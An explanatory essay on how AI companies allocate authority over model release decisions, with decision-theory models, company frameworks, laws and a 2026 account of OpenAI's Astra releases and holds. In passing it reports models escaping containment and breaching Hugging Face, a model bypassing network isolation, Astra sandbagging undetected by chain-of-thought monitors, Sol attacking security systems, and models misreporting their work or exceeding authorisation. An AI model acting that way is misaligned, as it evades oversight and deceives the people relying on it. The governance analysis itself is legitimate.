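# Letting an internal safety team decide AI model releases

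## The release decision and a team with its own view of risk

The release decision is an AI company's choice about whether to let people outside the company use a new model it has trained. At frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, an internal safety team tests each model beforehand. The team checks whether the model can help someone acquire a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people who use it. The team reports its findings to the company's leaders, who can release the model, release it with restrictions, send it back for more work, or shelve it.

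Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger of frontier AI could stem from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", including whether to release a model. A company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, even if it never writes down a figure. For instance, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

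Choosing who inside the company should make the release decision is a delegation problem. Economists and political scientists call the party that initially holds a decision the principal, and the party that advises or decides on its behalf the agent. Here the principal is the company's leadership or board, and the agent is the safety team. People delegate to agents who know more than they do, and they mostly accept that those agents' aims differ somewhat from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. The paper is about delegation to AI systems, but its reasoning also applies to human agents.

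A false release puts out a model that the company should have held, and a false hold keeps back one that it should have released. "Should" refers to what the principal would choose if it knew everything the team knows. A release that turns out badly is not necessarily a false release, because a company can rightly release a model with a tiny chance of doing harm and then be unlucky.

The harm from a false hold is harder to see than the damage from a false release, because it consists of good things that never happen. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because its strong hacking skills produced both the danger and the benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The paper also reports that Mozilla used the model to find and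 fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

Withholding a model from the public also has a less obvious downside, because the company may go on using it internally, including to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand the technology and react to it, and concentrates power in the few companies that have it. Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026 and was still not public four months later. The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, but grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

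### Advice, veto and the last word

The company can give its safety team more or less power over a release:

- Advice: the team reports or recommends, and leadership remains free to do otherwise.
- Veto: the team can block a release but cannot order one.
- Joint approval: a release needs the consent of two named parties, say the chief executive and the head of safety.
- Full delegation: the team's decision to release or hold is final.

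If the safety team has a veto, a release goes ahead unless the team objects, whereas joint approval holds the release back until the team consents. An override lets a higher body reverse a decision already made, and a company can add one to either arrangement, for example by letting the board lift a veto. These powers need not apply to every model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could be required to notify its board or a regulator if a model's estimated risk exceeds a set level. The board or regulator might then have the right to veto the release, or the company might need its permission to go ahead.

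A company's written rules may differ from how it actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she won't if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because she fears her own choice would be worse.

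In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent's real authority depends on how often the principal and the agent each learn enough to judge a decision. Suppose busy leaders do so for 20% of decisions and the safety team for 90%. Leaders then choose for themselves in 20% of cases. In the other 80% they rely on the team, which has a recommendation nine times out of ten, so the team effectively makes 72% of the decisions without any formal authority. Conversely, a team may have a formal veto that nobody expects it to use. Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only for cases in which the principal cannot overrule the agent, as when an employee's contract gives an irrevocable right to make a particular decision.

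### The release threshold

How safe does a model have to be? The simplest answer needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the model does serious harm after release. Let B be the benefit if it proves safe and L the loss if it does serious harm, both in the same unit. Holding the model yields nothing. Releasing it yields B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so the expected value of release is

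(1 − p)B − pL.

The expected value of release is positive whenever p is below B/(B + L). This release threshold is the highest probability of serious harm at which a given party would still release the model. If the company sets B at 1 and L at 99, its threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and the expected value of release is 1 − 100p. A team that uses the same B but sets L at 999 has a threshold of 1/1000, or 0.1%.

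Doctors have used the same algebra since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. Holding a model corresponds to treating a patient, so the benefit is the loss avoided by holding a dangerous model, L, and the harm is the benefit forgone by holding a safe one, B. The threshold is then B/(B + L) again.

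The medical version also has a middle band, in which the doctor does best to order another test before deciding. Release decisions have a similar band. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as a loop in which the company reduces any unacceptable risk and assesses the model again, until the risk is acceptable and release can proceed. A hold is therefore often temporary.

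A company can also release a model with restricted access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm from a model by a factor that depends on how the company gives access to it. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and alter. Suppose a restricted release would keep half the benefit and a fifth of the loss, so that B is 0.5 and L is 19.8. With the company's numbers, it is better than full release once p exceeds about 0.6%, and better than holding the model back until p reaches about 2.5%. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis of models with hacking skills, a lead over attackers is what helps defenders, so giving defenders the model first can be better than both a general release and an embargo.

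B should also include the harm done by holding back a safe model. If holding it would do 0.5 units of damage, because defenders go without the model or the public falls behind, then releasing a safe model is worth 1.5 units more than holding it, and the company's threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

Companies rarely set out their decisions this way. Ziosi and colleagues find that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on these for now because risk estimates are so unreliable, and using risk thresholds to help set them. When companies do publish numbers, these may measure the model's behaviour and not the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two such criteria from the AI company xAI: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted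 queries, and its dishonesty rate on a test named MASK must stay below 1 in 2. Converting either figure into a probability of serious harm would take much more work. Under US aviation rules, by contrast, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Estimating the harm from AI is hard. Anterola and colleagues estimate harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the success rates and attack volumes themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to support any number. With inputs this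 uncertain, a company and its safety team can easily disagree without either being careless.

### Four ways to arrive at a hold

Suppose leadership puts the probability of harm from a model at 0.5%. By its own estimates, release is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it wants to release the model, but the team recommends a hold. The everyday term for the team, "risk-averse", covers at least four different situations.

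The team may think harm is more likely than leadership does. If it weighs gain and loss the same way as leadership but puts the probability of harm at 1.2%, it values release at 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

Or it may accept the 0.5%, agree about what the harm would look like, and mind it more. With L at 999, release is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Djulbegovic and colleagues build this kind of preference into the medical threshold. A patient who dreads the bleeding that a blood thinner can cause twice as much as the average patient needs twice the probability of disease before treatment makes sense, although the evidence about the drug is the same for both. (If the company and the team disagree about how many people the model would hurt, that is a disagreement about facts. It belongs with the estimates, even though it also enters the formula through L.)

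Economists use "risk-averse" in a stricter sense, for a person who values each further unit of good less than the one before, so that utility is a concave function of outcomes. Suppose a team values outcomes by the logarithm of everything at stake, which is 100 units before the release. A safe release raises the total to 101, and serious harm cuts it to 1. The gain in utility is ln(101/100), about 0.00995, and the loss is ln(100), about 4.6. The loss is now roughly 463 times the gain instead of 99 times, so the threshold falls to about 0.22%. This team would hold a release with a 0.5% chance of serious harm even though it accepts all of leadership's figures.

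Team members also have personal stakes in the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has private benefits, such as perks or the chance to show ability, that can pull his recommendation away from what is best for the principal. A safety team may well be pulled towards holding a release, because people ask who signed off after a disaster, while the credit for a good launch tends to go to those who built the product. If a safe launch is worth 0.02 to a team member's career and blame for harm is worth −10, that person's threshold for holding is a probability of harm of 0.02/10.02, or about 0.2%.

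| Source of the disagreement | Team's estimate | Team's threshold | What would turn the hold into a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate of the probability | 1.2% | 1% | Evidence that the probability is 0.5% |
| Heavier weight on the harm | 0.5% | 0.1% | A change in how much the team minds the harm |
| Concave utility | 0.5% | 0.22% | The same odds with much smaller stakes |
| Personal stakes | 0.5% | 0.2% | Protection from blame, or credit for sound releases |

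Leadership can hardly tell from a single hold which of these it faces. It helps if the team writes down its probability before making a recommendation, because if it honestly writes 0.5% and still holds the release, its estimate is not the reason.

Small stakes distinguish a team with concave utility from one that gives harm more weight. For a minor feature whose possible gain and loss are each a hundredth as large, 0.01 and 0.99, the team with logarithmic utility has a threshold of almost exactly 1%, the same as the company's, because its utility curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The team that gives harm ten times the weight the company does still has a threshold of 0.1%.

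The company can test whether personal stakes affect the team's decision by changing who takes the blame while keeping the model and the evidence the same. Financial incentives may work poorly for this test. Aghion and Tirole assume for simplicity that the agent is infinitely averse to risk in his own income, so he does not respond to such incentives.

New evidence resolves the disagreement only if differing estimates caused it. If further tests convince everyone that the probability is 0.5%, the team that had said 1.2% will agree to release, but a team with any of the other motives will still hold the model back. Evidence can still end the argument about a particular model by pushing its risk below everyone's threshold, but the argument will return with the next model whose risk falls between the thresholds.

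Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly distinguishes different beliefs about risk from different values, as when a company counts commercial gains that others do not. Where only beliefs differ, evidence can persuade the developer, who may even be grateful for it, though persuasion can take a long time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. The experts in that survey who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, so some of the gap may close with information. But when two people start that far apart, the same test result may not change either person's mind.

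### Biased compared with whom?

In the theory of delegation, bias is the difference between the decisions an agent and a principal would prefer given the same evidence, and the term doesn't imply fault. A safety team with a higher estimate of the risk than leadership is not biased if the two would agree once leadership had seen the team's evidence. The team is biased if they would still disagree because it gives more weight to harm, is more risk-averse, or has careers to protect.

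The definition measures bias relative to a principal, who need not be the company's leadership. Most of the harm in the scenarios that worry safety teams would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the company's figure of 99 covers only its own losses from lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would lose another 900, for a total of 999. If only the company gained from the release, the right threshold for everyone taken together would be 1/1000, or 0.1%. The team already uses that threshold, so the company would be the biased party.

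Outsiders also gain from releases, and the right threshold depends on how much. If they gain 2 units on top of the company's 1, the threshold for everyone is 3/1002, or about 0.3%. The team is too cautious by that standard, but its threshold is much closer than the company's 1%. If outsiders gain 9 units, the threshold is 10/1009, or about 1%, so the company's threshold is about right. In general, the company's threshold is too high for the public when outsiders bear a larger share of the harm than they receive of the benefit. Both shares are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues point out that shipping regulators have used company revenue as a stand-in for social benefit, and that revenue would leave out much of what AI might bring, such as advances in basic science.

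Opinion surveys give indirect evidence that the American public leans towards caution. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. Technology companies came fourth among the bodies that respondents wanted to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, 42% expected a negative one, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither survey measured what probability of harm people would accept, and someone who wants more regulation can still be happy to see a particular model released.

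The safety team also shouldn't be assumed to represent the public. Nobody outside the company chose its members, and people who work in AI may be less cautious than the public. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group listed. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, but the definition doesn't include an acceptable probability. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that "How safe is safe enough?" has no answer until society agrees on a trade-off between risk and benefit, and that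 efforts to govern AI have largely skipped that discussion. Until it takes place, a company that calls its safety team too cautious is judging the team against the company's own threshold, which may not be the right one.

### A running example

One numerical example is enough to compare the forms of authority. The principal is the company's leadership, with B = 1, L = 99 and a threshold of 1%. The agent is a safety team that sees the probability of harm for each finished model. Leadership knows only that this probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 1.6%.

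Leadership also cannot verify what the team tells it. Aghion and Tirole call such information soft, and the party receiving it has to take it as a suggestion. If the team could prove its risk estimate, leadership would apply its own threshold, and there would be little left to delegate. Real test results are only partly verifiable, since leaders can read a score but may be unable to judge how much danger it implies. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company facing a fixed risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates, while a cautious team facing a leadership threshold of 1% would be tempted to produce high ones.

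Without the team's help, leadership relies on the average probability, 0.8%. Because that is below 1%, it releases every model and gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per model on average. But 37.5% of these models have a probability above 1%, and each of them is a false release. If leadership could see each model's probability, it would release only the 62.5% of models below 1%. Their average probability is 0.5%, so leadership would gain an average of 0.5 per released model, or 0.3125 per model when those it holds are included. The team's knowledge is therefore worth at most 0.3125 − 0.2 = 0.1125 per model to leadership, a little over half of what it gains by releasing everything.

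How much of this benefit leadership can get depends on the team's own risk threshold. If that threshold is 0.1%, leadership and the team both want to release the safest 6.25% of models and hold the most dangerous 37.5%. They disagree about the remaining 56.25%.

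## Who holds the release decision at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published rules for handling severe risks from their models. None of the five gives its safety team the final decision on a release. Most leave that decision to senior leaders, with safety staff advising them. Anthropic has the strongest check on its chief executive, who needs the agreement of a second named officer.

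These rules establish only who has formal authority over releases, and it is hard for outsiders to see who actually decides. OpenAI offers the best chance to see this, because in September 2026 it released one version of its Astra model and shelved the next within four weeks.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs these safeguards during development. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

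The process begins with automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a new level, and it can ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. Another report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes.

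The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The group only gives advice, and it cannot block a release by delaying its recommendation, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive who dislikes a member's objections can decline to reappoint that member.

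The group has some power of its own. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. It also decides when to ask for deeper studies of a model that may be near the Critical level, and such studies take time. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect colleagues to find out, which probably gives the group more authority than its formal role suggests.

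Leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so the requirement for sufficient safeguards constrains a chief executive only as far as he or she is willing to apply it honestly. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust the safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

OpenAI's board can override the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body under the computer scientist Zico Kolter and gave it authority to delay a release. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, made when the company restructured in October 2025, also lets the committee halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee therefore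 has a veto, but its members are directors, not safety staff.

It is hard to tell how much this veto matters. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. If it never has, the committee may be deferring to management, or management may already be holding back any model it expects the committee to stop.

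The April 2025 framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, refers readers to the older document for details of who decides on releases. OpenAI's safety documentation for a later model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still applies the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but two weeks before it placed Astra at that level, it was still describing the update as future work.

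### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is charged with putting the policy into practice, must both approve a release. An objection from the officer is therefore enough to stop it, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can overrule an objection from the Safety Advisory Group. Requiring joint approval also holds back some additional models that are safe to release.

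How much the second signature adds depends on who gives it. Jared Kaplan was already a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer when he took the post in October 2024. Someone in that position may have a release threshold close to the chief executive's. If so, the two will rarely disagree about a model, and the arrangement differs little from leaving the decision with leadership. But a co-founder is much harder to pressure or replace than an employee on a one-year appointment, so a co-founder's refusal would probably hold.

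Joint approval at Anthropic does not give the safety team a veto. The team's researchers still advise on releases but can't withhold consent themselves. Joint approval does help them, because they need to convince only one person instead of two to stop a release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies wrote less specific rules in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Safety staff hold something close to joint approval if they dominate the governance body, but they only advise if product executives dominate it.

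Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the teams that built the model and, where needed, reviewers from other disciplines assess the remaining risk. A leadership team then approves the release, or asks for more testing or stronger safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework assigns identified risks to "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing them. It is much less clear about who can stop a launch if that work fails.

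| Company | Who makes the final decision | Role of safety staff | Form of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Advice, with a board override |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Researchers advise both; the officer can withhold consent | Joint approval between two senior leaders |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Prepare the case that the body reviews | Depends on who sits on the body |
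| Meta | A leadership team | Assess the remaining risk | Advice |
| xAI | Unclear | Risk owners reduce the risks assigned to them | Unclear |

### What the law requires

Neither California nor the European Union requires a company to give its safety team a vote on releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides on a release, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. The developer chooses who decides, so a company that left release decisions entirely to its chief executive could comply, as long as it described that arrangement truthfully.

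The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Safety staff still can't stop a release, but a chief executive who knows they might report one has another reason to listen to them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that do sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code assigns responsibility more specifically than California's law does. A signatory should give oversight of severe risks to a board committee or an independent body, and management of those risks to the executives who run the relevant business. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the work, but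 should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Internal or external auditors check this arrangement. The Code doesn't give the people who oversee or monitor the risks a veto over releases.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for OpenAI's compliance with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for its compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes that judgement, which means the chief executive does.

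### Pausing training in August

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that another of its models, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

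OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

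OpenAI did not name the people who ordered or ended these pauses, but it did describe one power to stop work that it has delegated to staff. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect an apparent serious security violation. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

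OpenAI trusts its staff to stop a training run in half an hour, which is the clearest case of them deciding for themselves. This decision is easy to delegate because there is no time to convene an advisory group, and a mistaken pause wastes some computing time before work resumes. The release of the finished model is reserved for the chief executive. Holding back a release by mistake is far more expensive, and the decision is less technical because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as judge the evidence.

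### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and cleared it for release anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases its argument largely on tests of the new safeguards. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

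When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Astra had more control over what it wrote there, and when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI judged that better behaviour and additional monitoring outweighed this. It also restricted access at first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers received the model on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow.

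In both documents, OpenAI refers to whoever made the decision as "we". Its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke about the launch on a call with reporters. Under the written rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate should have accepted it. There is no public account of what the group recommended or whether its members agreed.

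In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had planned to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It declared its safeguards sufficient 25 days after announcing that Astra might be at that level, and parts of the work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But OpenAI set the standard and decided that it had met it, so an adviser who thought the safeguards too weak would have been arguing against a standard that the company was still writing.

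### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before release. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The most detailed retelling is Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, in Greek. The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done, and more likely to go beyond what they had authorised. It carried on without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

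Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Jain, a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 had improved in this respect but become worse at staying within its limits. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that the company wants development to be safe both internally and when it ships models to users.

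Jain's statements fit three possibilities equally well. The safety team may have stopped the release, it may have recommended a hold that Altman accepted, or senior leaders may have decided by themselves and asked the head of safety to explain. The press accounts attribute the decision to "the company". They do not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a vote, or any action by the Safety and Security Committee. They also omit the test scores and the level that the model would have had to reach.

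It is unclear which procedure OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1. The Preparedness Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and deception matters mainly as evidence about whether a highly capable model might cause such harm on its own. OpenAI may have handled GPT-6.1 under the framework, since a successor to a Critical-level model needs strong safeguards against misbehaviour, or it may have applied the stricter alignment standards it introduced during the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is consistent with either, because it provides that determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group for review and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every release the framework covers.

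The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, makes it harder to tell what standard OpenAI applies. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had counted against GPT-6.1. The problem may have been much smaller this time, or other improvements may have made up for it, but OpenAI does not seem to hold back every model that is less candid than its predecessor.

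Holding GPT-6.1 also deprived users of less than it seemed to, because they already had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement. Suppose that improvement was worth 0.2, a fifth of the benefit of 1 in the running example, while the added loss from serious harm stayed at 99. The company's own threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Leaders could therefore release GPT-6 and hold an equally dangerous GPT-6.1 without changing their views about risk or giving the safety team more power.

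### What one hold reveals about authority

Outsiders can learn the most about who is in charge from a hold that the safety team wanted and leadership did not. In September 2026, OpenAI's leadership seems to have wanted to slow down as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman defending the August pause on the grounds that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Pachocki told reporters at the GPT-6 launch that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling. Later in September, Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development.

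Events also put pressure on OpenAI. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get around OpenAI's network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, and announced the GPT-6.1 decision during that halt. Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a chief executive with no special concern for safety might have hesitated to release a more deceptive model that week.

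The running example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks the team is as likely to make the decision as leadership, which would first see all of the team's evidence. Leadership, with a threshold of 1%, would hold 37.5% of models, while the team, with a threshold of 0.1%, would hold 93.75%. A hold is then 2.5 times as likely if the team decides, so seeing one should raise the outsider's estimate that it does from 50% to about 71%. But if recent events have lowered leadership's threshold to 0.4%, leadership would hold 75% of models, and a hold should raise the estimate only to about 56%. If leadership has become as cautious as the team, a hold provides no evidence about which of them decides.

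The release of GPT-6 Astra is no easier to interpret. If the safety team opposed it, the release shows that leadership makes the final decision in practice as well as formally. If the team was satisfied with the new safeguards, both would have chosen to release the model, so the release doesn't show which of them had the final say.

The GPT-6.1 hold shows at least that OpenAI's tests found a problem shortly before a planned launch, that the results reached someone with the power to act, and that this person or group stopped the launch the day before the company's annual developer conference. A safety team without any influence would have struggled to achieve that. It remains unknown whether the team could do the same if the chief executive were eager to release.

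OpenAI could answer much of this question from its own records, because it has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It could publish how many times each year leadership departed from the group's recommendation, whether toward more caution or less. That would show more about who has real authority than another announcement of a hold on a release, without revealing anything sensitive about the company's models. A count of zero would still be ambiguous, because advisers who expect to be overruled may not object.

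### Checking what insiders report

Whoever decides on a release relies on what the company's researchers report. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may both rely on the same assessment. If it understates a danger, both may approve the release in good faith. Requiring both to approve guards against one leader's recklessness or haste, but does much less against an error in the evidence they share.

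METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined one such assessment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered, among other things, how much AI was accelerating the company's own research, and METR concluded in November that the report understated the acceleration. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

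The error was an underestimate, the kind Koessler and colleagues warned about, rather than an exaggeration, which might tempt a cautious safety team. METR's finding does not show that anyone at Anthropic kept the estimate low on purpose. Progress was fast and hard to measure, and people inside a company can misjudge it honestly. The cause matters less to the question of who should decide than the fact that an outsider with access to the data caught an understatement in the company's account of its risks.

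An outside check is limited by how much the company lets the reviewer see. Anthropic let METR see internal data, but the published version redacts most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's board could presumably ask to see the full evidence, but regulators and the public have to rely on METR's judgement of it, much as a chief executive relies on the safety team's.

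## When giving the team the decision beats taking its advice

OpenAI and Meta leave release decisions to senior leaders, who hear from safety staff first. Economists have a well-known argument that a decision-maker should often hand the decision to an adviser, even one with somewhat different aims. The argument works for decisions on a sliding scale, such as how tightly to restrict access to a model, but not for a simple choice between releasing a model and withholding it. For that choice, leaders who keep the decision and listen to the team do at least as well as leaders who give it away, as long as a few assumptions are true.

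### Decisions on a sliding scale

Suppose leadership must choose how tightly to restrict a model, from 0 (open to everyone) to 1 (open to almost nobody). Leadership's preferred setting, θ, depends on how dangerous the model is, which only the team knows. Leadership thinks all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The team is more cautious and always wants a setting 0.1 above θ. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one it wants.

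If leadership believed any number the team reported, the team would add 0.1 to get its way. Leadership would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the team would add 0.2, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an expert in this position ends up reporting only which of several intervals the truth lies in. It also showed, under further assumptions, that the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

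With a bias of 0.1, the team can make at most two different reports. It says "light" when θ is below 0.3 and "strict" when θ is above it, and leadership responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because a team that sees exactly 0.3 wants a setting of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by switching reports. The "strict" interval is more than twice as wide as the "light" one, so leadership learns less from a cautious team's warnings than from its reassurances.

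For a bias b and N intervals, leadership's expected loss from taking advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term would be the loss if all the intervals were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal. N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. If leadership delegates, the team always chooses θ + b and leadership loses b². If leadership ignores the team and picks 0.5, it loses 1/12, or about 0.083.

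| Team's bias | Loss from delegating | Loss from taking advice | Most intervals possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 2 |
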